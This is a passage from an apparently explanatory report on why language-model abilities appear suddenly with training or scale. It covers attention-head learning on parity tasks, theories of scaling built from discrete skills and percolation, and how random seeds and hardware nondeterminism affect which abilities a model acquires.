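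A separate comparison gives some support for this. In models with 410 million weights, the researchers compared the 16 most important heads for different copying prompts. The sets overlapped nearly five times as much as randomly chosen sets would, although in one seed the overlap was barely above chance. Different prompts for the same task also became solvable at different training steps, so a test that averages over many prompts would show a more gradual rise than a single prompt does.

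### Three relevant positions out of sixteen

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed tasks for which they knew it. One task gives the model 16 random bits and requires it to produce 16 more. Each new bit depends on three of the original ones, and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1 and 0 otherwise. The researchers choose the positions at random but keep them fixed throughout a training run.

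This rule is called parity, and a model that has found only part of the solution gets almost no sign that it is on the right track. If the three bits are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0, but changing any one of them changes the answer to 1, so someone who knew only two of the bits would still have to guess. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, and a choice that includes one or two of the right positions predicts the answer no better than a choice that includes none.

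A one-layer transformer with eight attention heads learned the task in jumps. Its total loss stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped each time the model learned to predict another of the 16 output bits. During one such drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the three relevant positions. With other random seeds, the model learned the bits in a different order and at different times.

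The team then added a bonus to the attention scores at the right positions from the start, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. Nearly all the earlier training time had gone into finding the positions rather than calculating parity. The bonus also made a harder version learnable. With eight relevant positions out of 16, the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with the bonus learned the task in under 1,000.

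The difficulty depended on the number of positions and the share that mattered. With eight positions, the model could learn any pattern. With 16, it struggled most when about half of them mattered. With 32, it failed in nearly every case except the two simplest, where only one position or all of them mattered.

A second task shows that distance in the text can slow learning even when the pattern is simple. Each cell in a row changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours, and the model has to infer the rule from earlier rows. Models learned smoothly on short rows, but longer rows led to longer plateaus followed by sharper drops. At 512 cells per row, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When training included a bonus for attending to the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at any row length.

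More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern separately, so more heads give a model more chances to find one. This could explain why larger Pythia models learned earlier. But extra layers did not help on the parity task, where models with 8 or 12 layers failed and a one-layer model succeeded. MLP-Mixer, a network that learns fixed connections between positions instead of using attention, learned parity about ten times as fast as the transformer but did worse on the task with rows of cells.

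In these tasks, the relevant positions are the same in every example, whereas the position an induction head needs depends on the text. The team warns that learning patterns with text-dependent positions may work differently.

### A theory of copy heads

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) developed a mathematical theory of the previous-token head, which they call a copy head. Their model has one layer and one head, and its task is to output the token before each position. They take a Bayesian approach, asking which attention pattern is most probable given the number of training sequences and a preference for small weights.

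An attention head can spread its attention evenly over the whole sequence or attend only to the previous token. Spreading attention evenly needs no special weights, but attending to the previous token fits the data better, and that better fit matters more as the amount of data grows.

Attention in ordinary transformers uses softmax, a function that turns scores into shares that add up to 1. With softmax, the two patterns are separate optima, with worse solutions in between. When the amount of data passes a threshold, copying becomes the better pattern, and the most probable pattern switches abruptly to copying. Lavie and colleagues put the threshold at about 300 sequences in their main example, and trained networks changed at the same point. Physicists call this kind of change a first-order phase transition, as when water freezes.

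With linear attention, a simplified version without softmax, the head first learns to attend evenly to all tokens and then shifts gradually towards copying as the amount of data grows. The same task can therefore produce a jump or a smooth change, depending on whether the attention uses softmax.

The theory concerns the amount of training data, not the number of training steps. Each point on its curve represents a fully trained network. A network trained on 310 sequences still has to reach the copying pattern through many small changes to its weights, so a jump in the theory is compatible with the gradual progress that Nanda and colleagues measured within a single run.

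Lavie and colleagues' formula predicts the threshold for the softmax jump at different sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes, and it matched their experiments well. They nevertheless conclude that the jump gives no advance signal and is intrinsically unpredictable from what one can observe beforehand, which holds for someone who only watches the network's behaviour as the data grow. Similarly, water at 5°C contains no ice, but anyone who knows its freezing point can predict when ice will form. Nobody has such a formula for most abilities of language models.

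### From training time to model size

A jump during training can also produce a jump across model sizes. Developers usually compare models at the end of training, and the Pythia models all trained for the same number of steps. If larger models learn an ability earlier, any model too small to learn it within those steps will finish training without it.

Suppose three models follow the equation from the two-weight example and train for the same time, but each learns twice as fast as the next smaller one. If the slowest reaches 0.2% of the target, the middle one reaches 4% and the fastest 94%. Although the learning speed only doubles at each step, the ability seems to appear from almost nothing in the largest model. The three largest GPT-3 models showed a similar rise in three-digit addition, but the cause may have been different.

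On this account, a small model that lacks an ability may only need more training. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that models of different sizes did about equally well at the same pretraining loss. But an ordinary one-layer transformer does not form an induction circuit however long it trains, because the circuit needs heads in two layers. Size can therefore affect both how soon a model learns something and whether it can learn it at all. Chance also matters, since one model can make an abrupt gain by the end of training while another of the same size does not.

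Whether this explains the emergent abilities of the largest models is unknown. Baherwani and colleagues studied models with fewer than a billion weights, on tasks that need a one-token answer. Harder abilities, such as writing a working program or proving a theorem, probably require many circuits, including some that no one has identified. Attention patterns may be the obstacle there too, but a model could also lack facts or fail to combine steps that it can carry out separately.

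Tests on large models would also show whether changes inside a network can give early warning of a new ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes two encouraging cases. In one, attention to grammatical structure formed before a model improved on a grammar test, and suppressing that attention delayed the improvement. In the other, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was still on a plateau. But in nearly all such studies, the researchers already knew which ability had appeared and searched earlier checkpoints for its beginnings. A developer would have to recognise a half-formed circuit during training, without knowing what it will eventually do.

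## How many separate skills add up to smooth loss and sudden abilities

When induction heads form, a model gains an ability within a short stretch of training, but its loss curve shows only a small bump. If a model learns thousands of things this abruptly, each at a different time, the bumps could blend into the smooth curve of the scaling law. One theory derives the scaling law from separate skills in this way. Two other theories explain why abilities that draw on several skills or facts can improve together.

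### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text takes a very large number of skills, such as recalling one fact or carrying out one procedure. They call these skills quanta, after the indivisible packets of energy in physics, because a model either has a given skill or lacks it. In the simplest version, each token needs only one skill, and models learn the most frequently needed skills first. The share of tokens that need the *k*-th most common skill is

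$$p_k = \frac{A}{k^{1+a}}$$

where *a* is positive and the constant *A* makes the shares add up to 1. If *a* is 0.5, about 38% of tokens need the most common skill, and a thousandth as many need the hundredth.

Suppose that lacking a skill adds the same amount, Δ, to the loss on every token that needs it. A model that has learned the *n* most common skills then has a remaining loss of

$$\Delta\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}\frac{A}{k^{1+a}} \;\approx\; \frac{\Delta A}{a}\,n^{-a}$$

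With *a* at 0.5, doubling the number of skills cuts the remaining loss by 29%. If a model has 100 skills, learning one more cuts the remaining loss by only about 0.5%, but a test of that skill would show it going from absent to complete.

The number of skills a model can learn depends on its size and its training data. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, a model with ten times the weights holds ten times the skills, which cuts the remaining loss by 68%. Adding data helps less because each additional skill is rarer than the last. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the number of skills it can learn from *D* tokens grows as *D* to the power 1/(1 + *a*). Ten times the data then gives 4.6 times the skills and cuts the remaining loss by 54%.

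The theory also explains why some test scores jump and others climb gradually. If a test needs one skill, or a few of similar frequency, its score jumps when the model reaches those skills on the list. TriviaQA draws on thousands of facts, some common and some rare, so its scores should rise steadily, and they do.

### Five hundred parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data they had designed to satisfy it. Each example contains 100 random bits and a label that selects one of 500 tasks. Each task is a parity rule like the one in the previous section, with its own randomly chosen set of three bits. The task frequencies follow the power law with *a* = 0.4, so some tasks are much more common than others.

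The researchers trained networks with a single layer of 10 to 500 neurons between input and output. The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped, but the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly because the drops came at different times, starting with the common tasks. Networks solved more of the tasks when they were larger or had larger training sets.

The theory was less accurate about rates. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, a task ten times rarer should take ten times as long to learn, but it took about 6.5 times as long. The average loss should have fallen as training time to the power −0.29, but the measured exponent was −0.45. The exponents for network size and amount of data also differed from the predictions in some settings.

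Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the network with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each parity task has its own mathematical function, and learning one does not affect the others. The weights multiply one another, as in the two-weight example, so each skill follows an S-shaped curve. The team could therefore calculate scaling laws for training time, data, weights and compute, including the constant factors. The calculation shows that the mechanism works for parity tasks, but ordinary text may not divide into separate tasks.

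### Looking for steps in real text

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size. On most, it fell at several sizes, which they took as a sign that predicting these tokens takes several skills. This interpretation makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can add up to almost any falling curve. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

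They then tried to identify the skills. If a model makes two predictions using the same part of the network, the same weights should affect both. So they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently, calculated the gradient for each, and grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many of the groups made sense. In one, every token was the next number in a sequence.

The sizes of the groups provide a numerical test. The average loss fell as the number of weights to the power −0.083, so the size of a group should fall as its rank to the power −1.083. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the prediction. But the scaling law depends only on *a*, the distance of the exponent beyond −1, which could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Ten times the weights might therefore cut the remaining loss by anywhere from 9% to 64%.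 On the parity data, where the correct exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

The theory also links the exponent for size to the one for training time. For Pythia, it predicts that the loss falls as training time to the power −0.077. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents between −0.037 and −0.06, so the models improved more slowly than predicted.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracking the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs. Their models had 290 million to 6 billion weights and were trained on up to 300 billion tokens. A token's loss typically stayed flat, fell within a limited period and levelled off again. In the examples they show, the loss on a given token fell at about the same time in runs with different seeds.

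They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and called its midpoint the token's learning time. Models learned many tokens early and fewer and fewer later on, roughly following a power law. If *p*(*τ*) is the share of tokens with learning time *τ*, and *g* is the average shape of a drop, the loss should fall at time *t* at the rate

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

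This matched the measured rate closely. Similar calculations worked when the researchers varied the amount of data or model size instead of the training time.

Some of the agreement is automatic, because curves that fit every token's loss must also average out to roughly the overall loss. It is more informative that the loss drops in a similar shape for tokens learned early and late, so the form of the scaling law comes mainly from when the drops happen. However, the method fits one main drop to each token and would find one even if the loss had fallen in several smaller steps. An experiment on the training data is more persuasive: when the team gave more weight to texts whose tokens models usually learn during a chosen period, the loss on unseen text fell 11% faster.

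Learning to predict a token differs from learning a skill, though, and Wang and colleagues' curves don't show what the model learned. For a few simple tasks, the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues copied between checkpoints could plausibly be the underlying units.

The assumption that skills are independent is probably wrong. A model that cannot multiply single digits, for example, will struggle with long multiplication however many examples it sees. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the assumption and adds that the groups found from gradients are often hard to interpret. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) mentions evidence from language-model checkpoints that models learn component tasks before the tasks built from them. The order of learning therefore depends on which skills require others, as well as on frequency.

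### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, take the scaling law as given and ask why a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. Part of the answer is that most of the loss is unavoidable. They use the law that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models:

$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

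For a model with 10 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, this gives a loss of 2.11, of which 0.50 is avoidable. With ten times as many of each, the total loss falls by only 12%, to 1.86, but the avoidable part halves to 0.25.

Arora and Goyal argue that the model's misunderstandings show up in the avoidable part of the loss. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A person knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives both readings equal probability has a loss of 0.69 when asked who feared violence, and all of that loss is avoidable.

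The theory makes two main assumptions. The first is that understanding a passage takes a fixed number of skills, *s*, drawn at random from a long list. The second is that multiple-choice questions can test this understanding, and that the model's average loss on them closely follows its avoidable loss on ordinary text. The theory defines competence on a skill as the share of passages requiring it that the model understands, so a model can be partly competent.

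Suppose a model fails on 10% of passages. All the failures might involve the same few skills, in which case the model would be hopeless at those and nearly perfect at the rest. Because passages draw their skills at random, however, failures can concentrate only so far. If the model fails on a share *θ* of passages, at least 1 − *α* of the skills have a failure rate of at most *βθ*, for any *α* and *β* that satisfy

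$$H(\theta) < s\,\theta\left[\alpha\beta\ln\beta + (1-\alpha\beta)\ln\frac{1-\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

where *β* is above 1, *αβ* is below 1 and *H*(*θ*) = −*θ* ln *θ* − (1 − *θ*) ln(1 − *θ*). With 10% failures and 16 skills per passage, the formula guarantees that at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of about 24% or less. The guarantee gets stronger as passages need more skills. Arora and Goyal therefore expect difficult text to teach models more than simple text at the same loss, though they knew of no study that had tested this.

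The argument extends to combinations of skills if passages are joined in random pairs. If a model fails on 5% of single passages, no more than 10% of pairs contain a passage it fails on. Each passage uses *s* random skills, so a pair uses 2*s*, which can also be counted as *s* random pairs of skills. The formula's guarantee for single skills at a 10% failure rate therefore holds for pairs of skills at a 5% failure rate. Halving the avoidable loss again extends the guarantee to sets of four skills. By the Chinchilla law, each halving takes about ten times the weights and ten times the data, or 100 times the compute.

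Models cannot learn most such combinations one at a time. With 10,000 skills, there are more than 400 trillion possible sets of four. A model competent on a tenth of these could handle about 40 trillion sets. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, it must have learned to combine skills in ways it never saw in training.

The theory explains why many abilities improve together, but it doesn't predict sharp jumps. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", because performance on most tasks improves gradually. The score on a task that requires all of several skills can still rise steeply, for the same reason that an exact-match score on a long answer can.

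Both assumptions are difficult to check. Nobody has a complete list of skills, and real passages don't draw on them at random. For example, a passage about chemical reactions is more likely than most to need arithmetic. On the second assumption, Arora and Goyal prove that one can always write a question whose error rate is limited by the avoidable loss, but the question is artificial, asking which of two lists contains the next word. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss have similar test scores, which gives some indirect support. But the theory can't predict how fast the loss will fall on mathematics compared with news, or at what loss a model will start to pass a particular exam.

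Researchers have tested the claim about combinations more directly. In 2023 Dingli Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, introduced Skill-Mix, which tests whether a model can write a short text on a given topic using several randomly chosen skills, such as metaphor and a particular form of logical argument. OpenAI's GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reports that smaller models trained on texts combining two or three skills also got better at combining four or five. So models can combine skills in new ways, but neither study tested whether halving the avoidable loss doubles the number of skills they can combine.

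### When small clusters join up

Knowledge may also improve suddenly when separate facts become connected. The mathematics comes from random graphs, which consist of points called nodes and links between randomly chosen pairs of nodes. With few links, the nodes form small clusters, which merge as the number of links grows.

The outcome depends on the average number of links per node, *c*, where each link counts once for each of the two nodes it joins. Imagine starting at one node and following its links outward. Each new node leads on average to *c* more. If *c* is below 1, the trail soon dies out, so every cluster is small. If *c* is above 1, the trail can continue through much of the graph, and one cluster becomes far larger than the rest. In a large graph, it contains a share *S* of the nodes that satisfies

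$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}$$

because a node is outside the largest cluster only if none of its links lead there, which has probability *e* to the power −*cS*. At 1.1 links per node, the largest cluster holds about 18% of nodes, at 1.5 links it holds 58%, and at 2 links it holds 80%. In a graph with a million nodes, going from 0.9 to 1.1 links per node takes only 100,000 extra links, but the largest cluster grows from a tiny share of the nodes to about 176,000.

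Physicists call this percolation, after liquid seeping through a porous material. The largest cluster's size stays near zero up to the threshold and then starts to climb steeply, much as the exam scores did in Du and colleagues' study. The climb starts without a jump, so at 1.01 links per node the cluster holds only about 2% of nodes.

### Which properties go with which things

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) applies percolation to a graph with things on one side and properties on the other. Each pairing in the training text adds a link. Suppose the text includes men who walk, lawyers who walk and men who are stoic, but never a stoic lawyer. A path leads from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", so a model could infer that lawyers can be stoic. "Telephone" and "ring" belong to a different cluster, so the model has no basis for inferring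 that lawyers ring.

With *m* things and *q* properties, and a probability *p* that any given pair has a link, a thing has *pq* links on average and a property has *pm*. A trail keeps going if the product of these two numbers is above 1, which puts the threshold at

$$p = \frac{1}{\sqrt{mq}}$$

or about √(*mq*) links in total. If a language had four times as many properties, a model would need to see only about twice as many pairs before most of them joined up.

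Lubana and colleagues tested this with an invented language of 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. Things could have only the properties of their own class, and the training text used 15% of the permitted pairs. The team trained a transformer to write sentences, unscramble them and build them from given words. They generated new sentences at every step, so the model could not benefit from memorising them.

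After about 100 steps, the model wrote grammatical sentences. Around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects belong together. Soon afterwards, it improved sharply at unscrambling and building sentences, mainly those that didn't depend on descriptions. When the model had to describe something, its accuracy stayed only slightly above 10%, which is what random guessing among ten classes would give. This accuracy later rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps, to 30% to 35%. The researchers calculated that memorised pairs could account for at most 20%, so the model must have inferred pairs it had never seen.

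They then tested the theory by changing the number of properties. The start of this last rise moved in proportion to the square root of that number, as predicted. The result held for both the accuracy of descriptions and the probability that the model gave to permitted words, so it doesn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. Before proposing the theory, the team had noticed that more properties delayed the rise, but they took the square root from graph theory, not from a fit to their data.

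The prediction failed for unscrambling sentences with descriptions. The delay grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the number of properties multiplied the delay by eight instead of doubling it. When the researchers doubled the number of things, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They suspect the model also has to learn a procedure for unscrambling, but they have no formula for how long that takes.

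The theory also poorly predicts when the rise begins. It puts the graph's threshold at about 4,000 links, or 0.25% of the permitted pairs. The team estimates that the model could have learned up to 15% of the pairs, some 60 times as many, before its accuracy began to rise. A model may need far more than a path between two words before it can use the connection. The experiment therefore supports the theory's prediction of how the threshold moves, but not of where it is.

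*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) connects percolation with the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues. Below the percolation threshold, the data consist of many separate clusters, and one limiting case appears to match the quantization model. In the percolation version, however, networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, rather than one after another.

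### Explaining jumps and forecasting them

A smooth scaling law is weak evidence for any of these theories, because researchers already knew about the law when they proposed the theories. Michaud and colleagues list several other theories that produce power laws. One is based on the number of dimensions in the data and doesn't require each skill to arrive suddenly.

The quantization model has helped explain other known results. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to suggest why a language model whose design can express more kinds of computation should scale better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain why larger models gain less when unique text is scarce, since repeating the same text does not add new rare skills. In both cases, though, a different explanation could fit equally well.

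To forecast a new ability, a developer would need information that the theories take for granted. The quantization model requires the frequency of the skill in the training text. A developer can count how often a text gives a museum's opening date, but it isn't clear which passages teach a model to find a bug in a program. Arora and Goyal's theory requires the avoidable loss, which depends on how well people could predict the same text. The percolation theory requires knowing which facts must be connected. Lubana and colleagues knew this because they had invented the language, and they left tests on ordinary language models for later work.

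They do suggest a practical approach that doesn't require the whole graph. If several tasks improve at the same time, researchers can look for a structure the tasks share, such as grammar, and develop a test for it. In another training run, a rising score on that test would be a warning that the other abilities may soon follow. This would work only for abilities whose prerequisites researchers have already seen in an earlier model.

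None of the three theories has yet predicted the scale at which a large language model would gain a particular ability. Researchers could test them fairly by adding an invented skill to the training text at several frequencies and forecasting when models will learn it. If skills are independent and learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, a skill that appears a tenth as often should take ten times as long to learn. A much smaller increase would suggest that the model had spent most of its time learning something else the skill required.

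## How chance in training decides which abilities a model gets

Two training runs with the same code, data and number of weights can produce models with different abilities. For example, some of the smallest Pythia models learned to copy a string, while others of the same size never did. Most plots of ability against scale show only one model per size, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of chance.

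### What differs between runs

Training runs with the same recipe differ in their starting weights, the order of the training examples and how the hardware rounds numbers. The random seed fixes the first two but not the rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, with three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

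A graphics chip splits large sums among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can vary. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes 1,000 training runs of a small network that sorts scientific papers by subject. The settings were identical, but all 1,000 networks ended up with different weights. Developers can make training repeatable on one type of chip, though this slows it down. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that different types of chip can still produce different models because they divide the work differently.

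Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, compared these sources of chance. For each source, they trained 100 small image classifiers, varying only that source. Accuracy was about 90% with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points, whichever source they varied. Any two networks disagreed on about 11% of the pictures. Rounding alone caused as much variation as new starting weights.

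They then changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the training data, the altered network had an accuracy of 41%, compared with 31% for the original. Both finished at about 90%.

### When small changes matter

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested when during training a network is this sensitive. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both on the same examples in the same order, with repeatable arithmetic, so any later difference came from that one change.

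One way to compare the two trained networks is the distance between their weights, but distant networks can work in the same way. The team's main measure was the loss barrier. They mixed the two sets of weights, *θ* and *θ*′, in different proportions *α* and looked for the largest rise in the loss *ℓ* above that of the originals:

$$B = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\left[\ell\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\right]$$

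In the earlier example of a network with two weights, whose output is their product and whose target is 1, one training run could end with both weights at 1 and another with both at −1. Each result has a loss of zero, but halfway between them both weights are 0 and the loss is ½, so the barrier is ½. The two trained networks give the same output, so a barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they behave differently.

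Barriers between larger networks can be misleading for a similar reason. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the output. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as they could, but the barriers did not shrink. They also found that the signals in the networks' last layers differed more where the barriers were higher. The networks had probably learned different solutions, although a better way of matching neurons might have lowered the barriers.

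In the main experiments, on small image classifiers, a change one ten-thousandth the size of the starting weights produced a large barrier if made at the start of training. Changing a single weight was enough. After only 0.5% of training, the same changes had much less effect. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth the size of the starting weights to produce a barrier. Test accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% throughout, so it did not show that the networks had diverged.

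Summers and Dinneen found nearly as much variation in accuracy when they introduced randomness only after a tenth of training, which seems to contradict this. But they continued the randomness until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made a single change. Two networks with no barrier between them can also answer individual questions differently. The most likely explanation is that the earliest steps largely determine the kind of solution, and later randomness changes the details.

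For language models, Kwok and colleagues tested only further training of models that others had pretrained. Longer pretraining sometimes made these models more sensitive, unlike in the image networks. The results therefore don't show when in pretraining chance has most of its effect on a language model's abilities.

### The same test score with different abilities

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, gave an early example of chance deciding an ability. They trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks for matching words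 will judge that it does. On these pairs, the scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work in which loss barriers separated the copies that handled such sentences relatively well from those that failed. In this case, at least, a barrier corresponded to a difference in ability.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data, and nothing in the procedure favours the ones that behave well.

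Underspecification differs from a fault in the data. In one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around spots they thought were cancerous. A classifier could score better on those photographs by relying on the ink, so one would expect every run to learn to do so. With underspecification, only some runs learn an undesirable behavior. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences between seeds in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

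Something similar could happen with emergent abilities, since two models could have almost the same pretraining loss even if only one can add.

### Two clusters of results in long addition

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that chance explains many sudden jumps in ability with scale. They trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers with 40. To make this feasible, the models wrote the answer starting from the last digit, and markers showed which digits lined up. They varied the number of layers and attention heads per layer, and trained 200 models with different random seeds at each size.

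At many model sizes, the exact-match scores formed a low cluster and a high cluster, with few models in between. As model size increased, the most common score jumped, while the mean score, the share of runs scoring above 20%, and the average score of those runs rose more smoothly. The main exception was a sharp rise between two and three layers.

Because exact-match scoring can create jumps, the researchers also used a continuous error measure:

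$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_i L_i(x)$$

*X* is the set of test sums, and *Lᵢ*(*x*) is the loss on token *i* of sum *x*, given the correct tokens before it. The measure takes the highest token loss in each sum, then averages these maximums over all the sums. If a model gives almost 100% probability to 39 of the correct digits but only 1% to the fortieth, its maximum loss is 4.6 but its average loss is about 0.12, which would make the failure look minor.

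The maximum has no threshold, so a small change in the probabilities changes it only a little, yet the results still formed clusters. Because the maximum depends on the worst digit, it could exaggerate the gap between good and bad runs. The team's later experiment on exam questions avoided this problem by using ordinary loss.

### How a gradual change in luck looks like a jump

If successful runs score *s*, failed runs score *f* and the chance of success is *p*, the mean score is

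$$ps + (1-p)f$$

Suppose successful runs always score 90% and failed runs 0%, and that larger models succeed more often:

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score | Typical single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Second | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The mean rises steadily, while the typical run jumps from 0% to 90%. If many laboratories each trained one model per size, about 71% would see a single jump, but at different sizes. The jump would come at the second size for 15% of the laboratories, at the third for 34% and at the fourth for 23%. Another 25% would see the ability appear and then disappear in a larger model.

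Zhao and colleagues found the same variety in a counting task. When they drew one curve per seed, seed 93 gave the sharpest jump and seed 205 gave an almost straight line. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights at different model sizes, so each curve connects results from independent random draws.

The size a model needs to learn something can therefore mean either the smallest size at which any run succeeds, called the minimum capacity, or the size at which most runs succeed. In the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two heads per layer, while the most common score jumped only in larger models. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably overestimate the minimum capacity. If 10% of runs succeed, the researcher needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

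Some failed runs might also have succeeded with longer training, if Baherwani and colleagues are right that larger models simply find the necessary attention patterns sooner.

Chance can make larger models look worse. In the counting task, adding heads at first lowered the mean score and later raised it, but the average among successful runs rose throughout. The mean fell at first because a smaller share of runs succeeded. This could also explain why performance on some language-model tasks gets worse before it improves, a pattern Wei noted.

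### Exam questions and grammar

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For the version with half a billion weights, they used 80 different sets of random numbers for each mixture.

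When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most of the 80 models scored close to 0%. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. When the share exceeded 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. A version with 1.5 billion weights consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU data.

The two clusters also appeared in the loss, and Hartigan's dip test confirmed that they were unlikely to be due to chance. The test plots the share of runs at or below each value. If the results have a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, whereas two clusters make it rise, level off and rise again. The test measures the largest gap between the actual curve and the closest curve that results with a single peak could produce. With 10% MMLU data, a gap this large would occur less than once in 1,000 times if there were only one peak. The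 general training loss of 80 runs formed a single smooth peak, so the runs differed much more on the exam than in overall training.

But a model can score 25% on MMLU by guessing. Models in the upper cluster differed from those in the lower one mainly in having learned to answer with a letter. Some also recovered a little knowledge, but Qwen2.5 had that knowledge before the researchers replaced its layers. The experiment shows that chance can decide whether a model relearns an answer format, but not that it decides whether a model can do chemistry.

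The comparison between model sizes is also weaker than it looks. The larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so the extra training may explain part of the larger model's success. It is also unclear how many versions of the larger model were trained for each mixture, since the number is 80 in the main text but 20 in an appendix.

Zhao and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary correctly produces a question that begins "Does my unicorn", while moving the first produces one that begins "Doesn't". The three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored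 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but chance still determined which rule each one learned.

### Language models pretrained several times

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released most of the repeated Pythia runs. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the ten models with 410 million weights, whose loss suddenly spiked during training. Agreement on individual questions was only moderate. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of models scored about 0.5. With four equally common answers, that would mean giving the same answer about 62% of the time.

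The weights of the two bad runs began to look unusual long before their scores fell. But the researchers couldn't reliably predict the final scores until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, which is too late to save much computing time.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used half of these seeds to measure how much the models' next-token probabilities differed. Between training steps 16 and 256, the models became more alike as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context and grew apart, even though every model was improving. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, but the smallest finished about as different from one another as they had started. The models differed most in their predictions of rare words.

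Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten much larger models, with 7 billion weights each, on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting weights. Scores on most tests had a standard deviation below one percentage point. On TriviaQA, the mean was 42.7% and the standard deviation was 0.45 points.

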